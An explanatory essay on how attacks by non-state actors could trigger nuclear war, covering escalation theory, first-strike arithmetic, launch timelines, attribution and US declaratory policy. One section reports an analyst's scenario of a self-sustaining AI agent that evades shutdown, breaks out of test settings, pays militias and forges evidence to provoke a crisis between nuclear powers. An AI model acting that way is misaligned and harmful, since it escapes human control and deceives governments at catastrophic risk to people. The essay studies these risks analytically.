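# Nuclear escalation after an attack by a non-state actor with advanced technology

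## How an attack by a non-state actor could lead to nuclear use

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They developed these weapons, and their doctrines for using them, mostly with other states in mind. But an attack may also come from a non-state actor, meaning an attacker that no government commands, such as an armed group, a criminal gang, a lone hacker, or a rogue AI (an AI system that takes harmful actions outside any person's control). Such an attacker could bring about nuclear use without having a nuclear weapon, either by hurting a nuclear-armed state so badly that its leaders use their own, or by drawing that state into a fight with another nuclear power.

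In the extreme case, a third party's actions bring about a nuclear war between two states, which strategists call catalytic nuclear war. Judging how likely this or a less extreme version is requires a few ideas from nuclear strategy. Several date from the late 1950s, when American analysts tried to work out why two governments that both wanted to avoid war might still attack each other.

### Three kinds of escalation

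Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. These thresholds depend on each side's judgement, so one government can cross another's without noticing. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describe the three usual categories of escalation in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state acts on purpose but does not expect to cross its rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act.

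Earlier wars include examples of inadvertent and accidental escalation. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced north through Korea, and American leaders dismissed the possibility that this would bring China into the war. Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in an army, which makes the advance a case of inadvertent escalation. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain deliberately bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months.

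The distinction matters because each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. A threat of punishment can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but a government that does not know it is about to cross a line needs information instead. Threats also cannot prevent accidents, such as a navigator using the wrong map. An attack by a non-state actor is harder to classify, because a militant group may deliberately escalate to make two states fight, while the government that retaliates may intend only one limited punishment.

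Whatever starts the escalation, someone still has to order the nuclear strike. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960): "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident, a false alarm or a piece of mischief can trigger a decision, so the remedy must include constraints on decisions as well as the prevention of accidents. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, offers some historical support for this, pointing out that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Nuclear use is likely to require a national leader's express decision in every major nuclear power, according to *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022), a study from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The question is therefore why a leader would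 order a nuclear strike after an attack by a non-state actor.

### The incentive to strike first

The simplest reason a state might use nuclear weapons is fear that its opponent will strike first. Second-strike capability means having forces that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, such as submarines at sea, mobile launchers, and missiles in hardened silos. Durkalec and colleagues find that all the nuclear powers accept the basic idea, though each interprets it differently. When both sides have such forces, neither gains much by striking first, even if it fears war. This situation is called crisis stability.

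A small calculation, offered purely as an illustration, makes the idea exact. Suppose that a leader believes with probability q that a rival is about to launch a nuclear attack. Striking first makes war certain, at a cost of W. Waiting costs nothing if the rival was never going to attack. If the rival does attack, the war costs W + D, where D is the extra damage that going first would have avoided. The expected cost of waiting is therefore q(W + D), and the leader gains by striking first only if that exceeds W, which is to say only if

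q > W / (W + D)

Suppose W is 100 and D is 10, in arbitrary units. The threshold is then 100/110, or 0.91, so the leader would have to be more than 91 per cent sure of an incoming attack before a first strike made sense even on this arithmetic. If D is 50 instead, the threshold drops to 100/150, or 0.67.

Survivable forces keep D small. If a surprise attack would destroy most of a country's missiles and kill the people who could order their use, going second is far worse than going first. If the country's submarines would survive, a leader loses relatively little by waiting, even if the attack comes. With D at 1 the threshold is 0.99, and with D at zero no degree of suspicion justifies striking. The rival's survivable forces also keep D small, because a first strike that leaves the rival's submarines intact does little to reduce retaliation.

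The calculation is a simpler version of the expected-value model in Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), in which each superpower chooses between Strike and Wait, and the two options are equally good at some probability of a rival attack. The simpler version leaves out the rival's own calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling had asked whether two rational players could reason their way into war by considering each other's calculations. Each fears attack a little. Each also knows that the other's fear gives it a reason to attack, so each has grounds to be somewhat more afraid, and the initial probabilities grow by what Schelling called a "multiplier" effect. Secure forces weaken this effect on both sides. A country that has them can wait more safely, so it is less likely to strike, and its rival, knowing this, can also wait more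 safely.

An advantage in striking first does not make war inevitable. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell accepted that a first strike may look like "the least of evils" when war seems likely enough, but he constructed games in which the crisis stays completely stable despite first-strike advantages. Less reassuringly, leaders may not calculate like this at all. Durkalec and colleagues note that people take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A leader who expects to lose an arsenal may therefore take a bigger gamble to avoid losing it. The thresholds of 0.91 and 0.67 are best read as showing only the direction of the pressure on leaders.

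### Minutes to decide

Missiles in fixed silos are the hardest part of an arsenal to protect because the enemy knows where they are. One way to avoid losing them in an attack is launch on warning, which means firing them after sensors report the attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, later published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, suggested that launch on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. The United States adopted a version called launch under attack in 1979, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, and successive administrations have kept it as an option.

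The policy gives a president very little time between learning of an attack and having to choose a response. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out the American decision process minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after a Russian missile launch | Events in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
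| 4 | Early-warning teams must report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
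| 17–22 | The president gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it, and crews check that it is genuine |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows "at best 2-3 minutes" out of a flight of about thirty. The two figures nearly agree if the president insists on waiting for radar confirmation, which in Blair's sequence may not come until minute 15, leaving two of the seven minutes. A missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could arrive about ten minutes after launch, when the president in Blair's schedule has only just heard the options. American submarines can wait to fire until after an attack, because they are a second-strike force. Blair has them starting at minute 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have begun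 to land.

In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes the existing American warning systems, which detect and track possible launches, as semi-automated because human operators interpret the data.

India and Pakistan would not have time for the same sequence. The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that a missile fired from one country could reach its target in the other in as little as 300 seconds. *Night of Murder*, Lewis's study of the two countries' 2019 crisis, gives flight times of about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to New Delhi and less than six for an Indian Pralay to Islamabad. Scientific American reported that radar could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch, which would leave 190 seconds of a 300-second flight for the remaining steps. American scientists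 once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

Mian and colleagues concluded that warning time in South Asia would at best be enough to confirm that the signal was genuine, leaving leaders no time to consult or deliberate. Any launch on warning would have to be automatic. Leaders there need not fire within five minutes, since they can also absorb the attack and retaliate later. But because the distance is so short, the pressure to fire comes earlier in a crisis, before anything has been launched. Lewis argues that an attacker would do better to strike while the other side's missiles are still in their garrisons, and that India in particular may be tempted to do so. Many Indian experts reject that reading of their country's strategy.

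In March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile that flew for 6 minutes and 46 seconds and crashed in Pakistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. It spent more than half of that time in Pakistani airspace. The incident did not escalate, but it involved only one missile and happened in a calm month.

### An attack that puts no missiles in the air

Governments designed launch on warning for attacks in which leaders must decide whether to retaliate before incoming warheads destroy their ability to do so. An attack by a non-state actor, such as a bomb in a railway station or malware in a power grid, does not impose that deadline. By the time leaders learn of the attack, the damage has happened or is under way, no warheads are approaching, and the victim will be as able to retaliate next week as it is tonight. This is the main difference between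 the two kinds of attack, and it is a strong reason for restraint.

A study by IDA, a research centre that works for the US Defense Department, lists three circumstances in which the United States might benefit from using nuclear weapons promptly: to restore deterrence after an adversary's nuclear strikes, to limit an adversary's nuclear forces before they are used, and to use American forces before an attack destroys them or disables the command system. An ordinary terrorist attack or hack creates none of these circumstances. Even when one of them exists, the president may have hours or days to decide, and can always decline to strike and keep gathering information.

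Waiting is also useful here because attribution, finding out who carried out an attack and who ordered it, usually improves with time. Durkalec and colleagues expect nuclear decisions to be more deliberative when there is more time, and a leader who waits a week after a bombing may learn that the obvious suspect was not involved. Leaders also face pressure to act, since voters want a response and the attacker may strike again. But these pressures build over days and weeks, and a conventional response can satisfy them.

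The pressure to decide quickly returns under two conditions. If leaders conclude that a nuclear rival is behind the attack and that worse is coming, q rises. If the attack damages or blinds their own nuclear forces, D rises. For example, a leader in a severe crisis might already put the chance of a rival's attack at 0.7. With W at 100 and D at 10, the threshold is 0.91, so waiting is the better choice. If a cyberattack then disables part of the command network and the leader fears having little left to retaliate with, D rises to 50 and the threshold falls to 0.67. Striking first is now the better choice under the formula, even though the leader still puts the chance of a rival's attack at 0.7.

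The same attack in peacetime would not have this effect. A leader who puts the chance of a rival's strike at 0.05 would gain by going first only if D exceeded 1,900, nineteen times the loss from the war itself. Relations between the nuclear powers at the time of the attack may therefore matter more than the attack itself. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) similarly argues that crises differ in kind, partly in how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first.

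During a crisis, even a minor intrusion could lead to nuclear use. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a bear tripped the perimeter alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm announcing that war had begun sounded by mistake. An officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. The story comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, and the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* retells it.

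Governments can also reduce their own decision time before any attack occurs. Cyber weapons and better surveillance may come to threaten retaliatory forces without any nuclear explosion. The *Introduction* says that states may respond by adopting launch on warning for newly vulnerable weapons, lowering their thresholds for nuclear use, or letting field commanders fire without a new order. These measures protect the ability to retaliate, but they leave less time to discover that the attacker was a gang or a faulty program.

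### Four routes to nuclear use

An attack by a non-state actor could lead to nuclear use in four ways, which differ in who is attacked and how much time pressure matters.

The most direct route is a *nuclear reply*, in which the victim deliberately uses a nuclear weapon against the attacker, the host state where the attacker operates, or the sponsor state that arms, funds or directs it. For example, an armed group might kill hundreds of thousands of people with a pathogen, and the victim might then destroy the group's bases with a nuclear weapon. Decision time plays almost no part, because the leaders could take a month to decide. If anything holds them back, it is doctrine, morality, fear of other states' reactions and the lack of a worthwhile target, since a hacker or a rogue AI, for instance, may have no base to destroy.

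In *climbing retaliation*, the victim strikes a nuclear-armed state that hosts or sponsors the attackers with conventional weapons, and the fighting escalates. In February 2019 a suicide attack in Kashmir killed 46 policemen, by Lewis's count. Twelve days later India bombed what it called a terrorist training camp at Balakot in Pakistan, and Pakistan then shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, reportedly considered firing missiles if Pakistan did not return the pilot, and Pakistani officials said they would have answered "three times over". Accounts differ on whether the Indian threat was a bluff. Pakistan released the pilot and the crisis eased. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that India's responses to terrorism grew in intensity and scope across three crises between 2016 and 2025, though it calls this only a possible trend.

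Escalating retaliation begins slowly, and each government has days to choose its next step. The escalation may be inadvertent at every stage, with each strike meant to be the last. The time to decide shrinks to minutes only in the late stages, when the two countries are firing missiles that arrive within minutes and neither can tell at launch whether the other's warheads are nuclear. Durkalec and colleagues report a growing consensus that the most likely path to nuclear war today is the escalation of a local or regional conventional conflict, which a militant attack can start.

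The third possibility is a *wrong culprit*, in which the victim blames a nuclear-armed state that did not order the attack. A criminal gang's malware might black out a capital during a border standoff, and the government might take it for the start of an attack by the rival. The attacker may have made the attack look like someone else's, which is called a false flag, or the victim may have guessed wrong. Investigators can correct the error only if leaders give them enough time. Schelling wrote in 1960 that after possible mischief by a third party, the two powers might need a way to assure each other that neither was treating the incident as more than an accident.

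Leaders have the least time to decide when an attack poses a *threat to nuclear forces*. The attack damages or blinds the victim's nuclear forces, or its nuclear command and control (the people, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use), and the leaders fear losing what is left. The attacker may not have intended this. SIPRI describes how conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, command systems and launchers, which specialists call entanglement. In its example, a state carries out an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that serves both kinds of force, and the victim responds as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. A hacker who disabled the same satellite would leave the same gap in the victim's warning. Correct attribution would help, but it would not restore the satellite, and a nuclear rival that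 had nothing to do with the attack could still take advantage of the hours in which the victim's warning is impaired.

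## The argument that a third party can start a nuclear war

American strategists in the 1950s borrowed the word "catalyst" from chemistry to describe a fear about small nuclear powers. A catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being changed itself, and a tiny amount is often enough. Peter Hayes (2018) writes in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, a study from the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, that the strategists had in mind a weak state, usually China, that might provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that the small state would have a motive, because it would be the least damaged country at the end and its relative power would grow.

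With A and B for the two rivals and C for the third party, the argument has four premises:

1. C would gain from a war between A and B (the motive).
2. C can attack A, or make A believe that an attack is under way (the means).
3. A blames B (the culprit).
4. A strikes B before it learns the truth (the haste).

If all four hold, A and B fight a nuclear war that neither of them planned. Donald Kobe turned this into a formal theory in 1962, with tables showing whom each country would suspect, how it would retaliate and what the war would be worth to C.

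Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* also used the idea. In Schelling's 1960 summary of the plot, Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Britain and America make gestures at Cairo, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling suspected that the escalation was too easy, since two of the large countries in the story were planning a war anyway.

Governments also discussed the danger. At the Vienna arms talks in the spring of 1970, the Soviet delegate Vladimir Semenov asked for measures against war through "provocative attack by a third party", according to a telegram from the chief American delegate, Gerard Smith (1970), published with his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*. Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet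 ambassador that a later Soviet note seemed almost to suggest an alliance against countries that committed provocative acts. The ambassador replied that an agreement on provocative attack was the major political fact for Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. When Kissinger wrote to Nixon that Moscow wanted missile defences limited to stopping attacks by third countries, Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. None of this proves that Soviet leaders expected China to stage such an attack. Soviet troops had clashed with China's the year before, so Moscow had reason to want a joint front with Washington against Beijing in any case.

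### An attacker with nothing to gain

The Cold War version of this argument was weakest on motive. Anna Péczeli (2023), in the Livermore laboratory paper *How do non-state entities … impact escalation and deterrence?*, notes that many scholars doubted the plan because being discovered would guarantee serious retaliation. James Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, calls the fear of a Chinese plot "clearly absurd" because all-out nuclear war would have hurt China even as a bystander.

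Robert Ayson argued in his 2010 paper *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack* that an attacker could start a nuclear war without wanting one. If terrorists carried out a nuclear attack for reasons of their own, the victim's government would have to respond, and its response could get out of control and draw other nuclear states into the fighting. In a passage Hayes quotes, Ayson concluded only that it is "just possible" that a terrorist attack, especially a nuclear one, could set off a chain of events ending in a massive exchange between nuclear states. He therefore argued that leaders should worry about their own reaction as much as about the terrorists, even if some people think this gives the terrorists influence over state policy.

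Hayes develops the same idea, arguing that inadvertent nuclear war is possible and that nuclear terrorism may be the hardest of its possible causes for states to control. Nuclear terrorism may also occur when other pressures are already pushing states towards war. It can range from a credible threat to an attack on a reactor to an actual explosion, and these differ greatly in the damage they cause and in how uncertain leaders would be about who was responsible. Hayes concludes that an attack during a crisis could lead nuclear-armed states to first use.

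A third party's attack could lead to nuclear war by changing how states control their weapons. Negative controls prevent anyone from using a weapon without authority, and positive controls make sure that a legitimate order works. In a crisis, states tend to loosen negative controls and strengthen positive ones. Hayes expects a terrorist nuclear attack to push several states to do this at once, while each government guesses how the others will interpret its moves. Old enmities would influence these guesses. Hayes writes that many Japanese would first suspect a pro-North Korean association of Korean residents in Japan. Investigators might identify the attacker quickly if an insider was involved.

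Hayes prefers the word "trigger" to "catalyst", partly because a catalyst survives the reaction it causes, while the attackers would almost certainly die in the attack or in the hunt that followed. He also accepts that the shock might persuade rival states to stand down and pursue the group together, though he thinks this is much less likely.

The argument needs more assumptions if the attacker isn't trying to start a war. A group that wants A and B to fight will wait for a crisis between them and plant evidence against B. A group without that aim will do neither, so war would depend on its attack happening to coincide with a confrontation and on A wrongly blaming B without planted evidence.

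### Misleading the victim

James Johnson (2021) argues in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to start a nuclear war, because it can corrupt the information leaders rely on. He thinks this is fast becoming more accessible than acquiring a bomb. The possibility of a third party starting a nuclear war had seemed remote to many people because no terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon.

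Johnson starts from the premise that leaders in a crisis judge quickly, expect the worst of a rival and receive more data than anyone can check. He also assumes that investigators need time to trace a cyberattack and that conventional and nuclear forces often share networks. He concludes that under these conditions a third party could draw two nuclear powers into a confrontation, by accident or design, and could even deceive each into believing the other attacked first.

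Johnson gives several fictional scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a summary for the Modern War Institute. In one, someone floods social media with false satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move. A rival state cannot tell whether the images are genuine, its commanders press for action, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. Johnson grants that the strike could be averted if software exposed the fake or the accused state offered convincing reassurance through a private channel.

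His real example is much milder. In 2016 a website published a crude fake report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded with a veiled nuclear threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction. But a tweet is far less serious than a launch order, and the two countries were not in a crisis that gave anyone a reason to hurry.

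A second article by Johnson, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), classifies catalytic escalation as unintentional. That is right for A and B, who never meant to fight, though C may have intended every step.

Acton describes a version without deliberate deception. Several states may be preparing for war with the same opponent at once. China, Russia and North Korea, for instance, all have reasons to get inside the networks that serve American nuclear forces. Suppose that China has planted malicious software there to spy, and that American technicians find it during a confrontation with Russia. Political events may move faster than the investigation, and officials may feel that they must assume Russia is responsible. They might then mistake Chinese espionage for Russian preparations for a nuclear strike.

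Acton confines his analysis to intrusions by nuclear-armed states, but the reasoning applies equally to a gang or a lone hacker. In 1998, American officials mistook intrusions by teenagers for the work of Iraq. Acton leaves open how strong the pressure to escalate would be. The victim might respond less forcefully if it doubted who was responsible. But an intrusion could look like the start of an all-out attempt to disarm the victim, while a Chinese strike in the Cold War scenario would have been visibly limited.

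### An AI agent that pays for its own computing

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (September 2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggested that the third party could be an AI agent that "can economically sustain and extend [its] own operation without human involvement". Such an agent would earn or steal the money for its computing, which would make it much harder to shut down than a model running in one laboratory's data centre. Panda, writing after a summer in which AI systems had broken out of their test environments, thinks a plausible example of such an agent is getting closer.

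The agent could start a war without wanting one. Panda imagines A and B competing to regulate AI and the computers it runs on. If the new rules threatened the agent's infrastructure, a crisis between the two states could serve its goals. In other scenarios, the danger is a by-product of an ordinary aim, such as acquiring more computing power or competing with other agents.

The agent would use money and persuasion as well as hacking, and it would not have to access a nuclear system. It could pay a militia to start violence on a disputed border. It could also pose for years as an anonymous expert on B's missiles, build a perfect record, and then publish fabricated evidence during a crisis that B had moved warheads to a forward base. A's analysts would believe it because the source had never been wrong, so A would conclude that it had less warning time and raise its alert level. Panda notes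 that this assumes A is not using AI tools of similar ability.

Panda points out that even if A correctly traced the attack to an AI agent during a crisis, it might still believe that B controlled the agent. Investigators can look into who trained a militant group and whom it has fought before, but they may have far less evidence about a program running on rented computers.

Acton's objection to the Chinese plot also applies here. A nuclear war would wreck the power stations and data centres that keep the agent running, so a capable agent protecting its own computing would have reason to avoid one. The more believable danger is therefore an agent that wants only a crisis and misjudges how far the crisis will escalate, or one that pursues its goal without regard to nuclear risk. Human allies have a similar temptation to start a crisis, and Panda mentions small states that do so to bring in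 a nuclear-armed patron.

| Version | Motive | Means | Why a rival gets the blame | Why the victim does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War | Gain in relative power | A few nuclear weapons | The origin of the attack is unclear | Both superpowers fear a first strike |
| Ayson | None needed | A terrorist nuclear attack | The response itself may draw in another power | The response gets out of control |
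| Hayes | None needed | Nuclear threats, sabotage or explosions | The victim suspects a state sponsor | Forces are already on alert |
| Johnson | A wish to provoke conflict | Fake evidence and cyberattacks | False flags, possibly aimed at both sides | Too much data, too little time |
| Acton | Espionage is enough | Malware in nuclear networks | The current opponent is the obvious suspect | The crisis outruns the investigation |
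| Panda | Computing, or escape from regulation | Money, false identities and hacking | Forged clues, or belief that a rival runs the agent | Fear during a crisis |

### How far planted clues can move a leader

A forger's success depends on how evidence changes a leader's mind, and simple arithmetic gives some idea of the scale. The numbers here are purely an illustration. Suppose that an attack blacks out A's capital during a crisis, and A's leader starts with a belief of 0.30 that B did it. Investigators then find a piece of code which is twice as likely to turn up if B is guilty as if B is innocent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is

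new odds of guilt = old odds × P(clue if guilty) / P(clue if innocent)

The old odds are 0.30 to 0.70. Doubling them gives 0.60 to 0.70, a probability of 0.60/1.30, or 0.46. A second clue of the same strength raises the probability to 0.63, and a third raises it to 0.77.

In the earlier calculation of when a leader gains by striking first, the threshold was 0.67 if going second would be much worse than going first, and 0.91 if it would be only slightly worse. Three clues appear to be enough to pass the lower threshold, and it would take five to reach the higher one.

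But those thresholds apply to the chance that B is about to launch nuclear missiles, and the clues are evidence only about whether B caused the blackout. Suppose that an innocent B has no plans to attack. A leader who puts the chance of B's guilt at 0.77 would then reach the 0.67 threshold only by also believing that a guilty B was at least 86 per cent likely to follow up with missiles. Even a leader who was certain that a guilty B would do so would stay below the 0.91 threshold. Framing B for a blackout is therefore not enough to provoke a nuclear first strike unless the leader also expects missiles to follow. Conventional retaliation requires much less certainty, and a belief of 0.77 might well be enough. A forger would therefore find it easier to exploit escalating retaliation than to provoke a nuclear first strike directly.

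The multiplication also assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that if the leader already knew whether B was guilty, finding one clue would not change the chance of finding the others. Clues planted by a single forger are not independent, because a forger who plants one is likely to plant the rest.

Suppose that each clue appears with probability 0.8 if B is guilty and 0.4 if B is innocent. All three then appear with probability 0.512 if B is guilty and 0.064 if B is innocent, a ratio of eight, and the belief that B is guilty reaches 0.77 as before. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone planted all three clues if B is innocent. The probability of finding all three if B is innocent rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.064, or about 0.25. The ratio drops to two and the belief to 0.47, almost exactly what a single clue would justify. A fourth clue from the same set lowers the belief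 slightly, to 0.44, because a complete set is more likely to come from a forger than from a real culprit, who would probably have left at least one clue missing.

The correction works only for a leader who considers that someone may have forged the evidence. Clues planted by one forger seldom appear to come from the same source. Journalists might quote Panda's fake missile expert, an intelligence service might cite the journalists, and an ally might pass on the intelligence. The leader would then have three reports with one origin, and tracing them back takes time. The rival's behaviour can mislead in the same way. If A raises its alert level because of the forgery and B responds by raising its own, B's alert is real and looks like further evidence of guilt, although the forger caused it.

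### Secure forces and direct contact

Survivable forces give a country time to check what happened before it responds. Schelling found it hard to imagine how mischief or a false alarm could bring on full-scale war without the urgency to strike first, and secure forces remove most of that urgency on both sides. If both countries have such forces, this is a serious objection to any version of the argument that ends in a hurried nuclear strike.

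Some states are better protected than others. Acton writes that fears of losing the nuclear deterrent are already acute in China, Russia and Pakistan, and most likely in North Korea. A cyberattack may also go unnoticed until a launch order fails, so a government that believes its rival has highly skilled hackers may suspect an attack without any sign of one. Its technicians may prefer to blame hackers when an ageing component fails. Acton does not think hackers could disable an arsenal permanently, because states keep several communication systems. He expects a "pause button" at best. But leaders act on what they believe about their forces, and a leader with ten minutes to decide may mistake a pause for a permanent loss.

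Cold War scholars also expected direct contact between leaders, along with better early warning, to make the plan fail. B can telephone A and deny responsibility, but a guilty B would do the same, so the denial should hardly change A's mind. An offer that a guilty state would be reluctant to make is better evidence of innocence. Schelling suggested that in an emergency each side might invite observers to inspect its forces, or accept surveillance that it would refuse in normal times. He also thought it would be difficult to end a high alert, because the side that relaxed first would be exposed. The two sides would have to relax in step.

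Washington and Moscow have had decades to prepare for such a conversation, but Péczeli finds that most of the newer nuclear rivalries have no risk-reduction measures. Communication channels can also carry false messages. Panda's AI agent might send them from one government to the other, and a human hoax caller reached Pakistan's president in 2008.

### Eight decades without such a war

No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, as Johnson notes in his summary for the Modern War Institute. Hayes reports that analysts put the chance of any nuclear war between states at 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, though he stresses that these estimates have no objective basis. If the risk had been 1 per cent in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war would be 0.46. At 0.1 per cent it would be 0.93, and at 5 per cent only 0.02. The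 absence of war is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but weak evidence for choosing between 0.1 and 1 per cent. The risk of catalytic war would be only part of the total risk of nuclear war between states.

Hayes cites a survey of eighty attacks on nuclear facilities between 1961 and 2016, of which 32 posed a substantial, verified threat. None led to nuclear war, which is fair evidence that governments do not react rashly to an initial shock. But there is no known case of a competent forger framing one nuclear power for an attack on another at the height of a crisis, so these cases are little help in predicting how leaders would respond to that.

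### The steps AI makes easier

AI helps forgers most. By 2023, Péczeli considered false video and audio cheap, widely available and far easier for non-state actors to use than an attack on nuclear command systems. A group that once needed skilled people to invent witnesses, documents and pictures can now generate them with AI and make them appear to come from unrelated sources. This undermines a leader's best defence, which is to check whether the evidence comes from independent sources. A program can also maintain a fake expert's reputation for years until a crisis arrives, giving attackers the choice of timing that Hayes's attackers lacked.

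Péczeli judged that breaking into nuclear command networks remained very difficult, because they are heavily protected and have many backups. AI systems have since become much better at finding ways into ordinary networks, so her judgement may need revising. But the same tools help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and they may also help investigators trace a fake.

A third party using AI would still need a crisis to start a nuclear war. AI alone does not make a submarine at sea easier to destroy, or make a blackout evidence of a coming missile attack. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch, but miscalculation and the speed of machines could make humans more likely to choose war.

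Governments' own choices will largely determine how AI affects the time leaders have to decide. Péczeli expects AI to give them more time in some cases by processing warning data faster. Johnson worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An operator might accept a forged missile track without checking it, and leaders would then use the time saved by the software to plan a response to an attack that never happened.

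## What nuclear states say they would do

Governments publish some of their rules for using nuclear weapons, known as declaratory policy. These statements don't bind leaders in a crisis, and the war plans behind them are secret, but they show which attackers officials had in mind, mostly states. No nuclear power publicly promises to respond to an attack by a non-state actor with nuclear weapons, though several use wording loose enough to permit it. The United States, Britain and France have also warned governments against helping terrorists.

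### The United States

In 2010 the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and comply with it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus* quotes the defence secretary, Robert Gates, as saying that such a state would face "a devastating conventional military response" if it used chemical or biological weapons. The administration kept the right to change the policy if the biological threat grew.

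The promise protects many of the countries where militants operate. Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen are non-nuclear members of the treaty, but Pakistan never joined. The promise does not cover militant groups themselves, because they are not states, but a nuclear strike on a group's camp would also hit the country it operates in.

The Trump administration repeated the promise in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) but reserved the right to adjust it as non-nuclear weapons developed. The review, like the 2010 one, limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances", but it added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or nuclear command, control and warning systems.

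The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review identifies a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack" by its target, so the weapon could be malware and the attacker could be anyone. A gang that blacked out half the country might qualify, depending on the meaning of "significant" and "strategic", which the review doesn't define. General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the policy was unchanged except for an added sentence. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, replied that the addition dramatically changed what counted as the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons. Selva has a point, because the 2010 review had already left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. NTI does too, because officials who want to argue for such a response after a blackout can now cite a published example.

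The 2018 review was more direct about terrorism. It warned that a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would be an extreme circumstance in which Washington could consider "the ultimate form of retaliation". This is about as close as any government has come in print to threatening a nuclear response to a non-state actor. However, the threat applies only after a nuclear attack, and the review conceded that nuclear weapons have a limited role against nuclear terrorism. It also did not specify whom the United States would strike. The preceding lines promise to hold "fully accountable" any state or group that helps terrorists get or use a nuclear device, which suggests that the target would be a sponsor, if investigators could identify one.

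The Biden administration removed the list of examples. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Officials considered two stricter policies, no first use and sole purpose. Under sole purpose, nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer nuclear attack. Officials rejected both policies because competitors were building non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage, and some allies were especially exposed to them. That reasoning concerns rival states. On nuclear terrorism, the review promises "response options" and better forensics but does not mention ultimate retaliation.

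The second Trump administration has gone back to the 2018 wording, so the sentence about infrastructure is current policy again. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no new posture review and called the first-term declaratory policy "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). In August, he announced no change and said there was "nothing to improve" in the language on extreme circumstances (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026).

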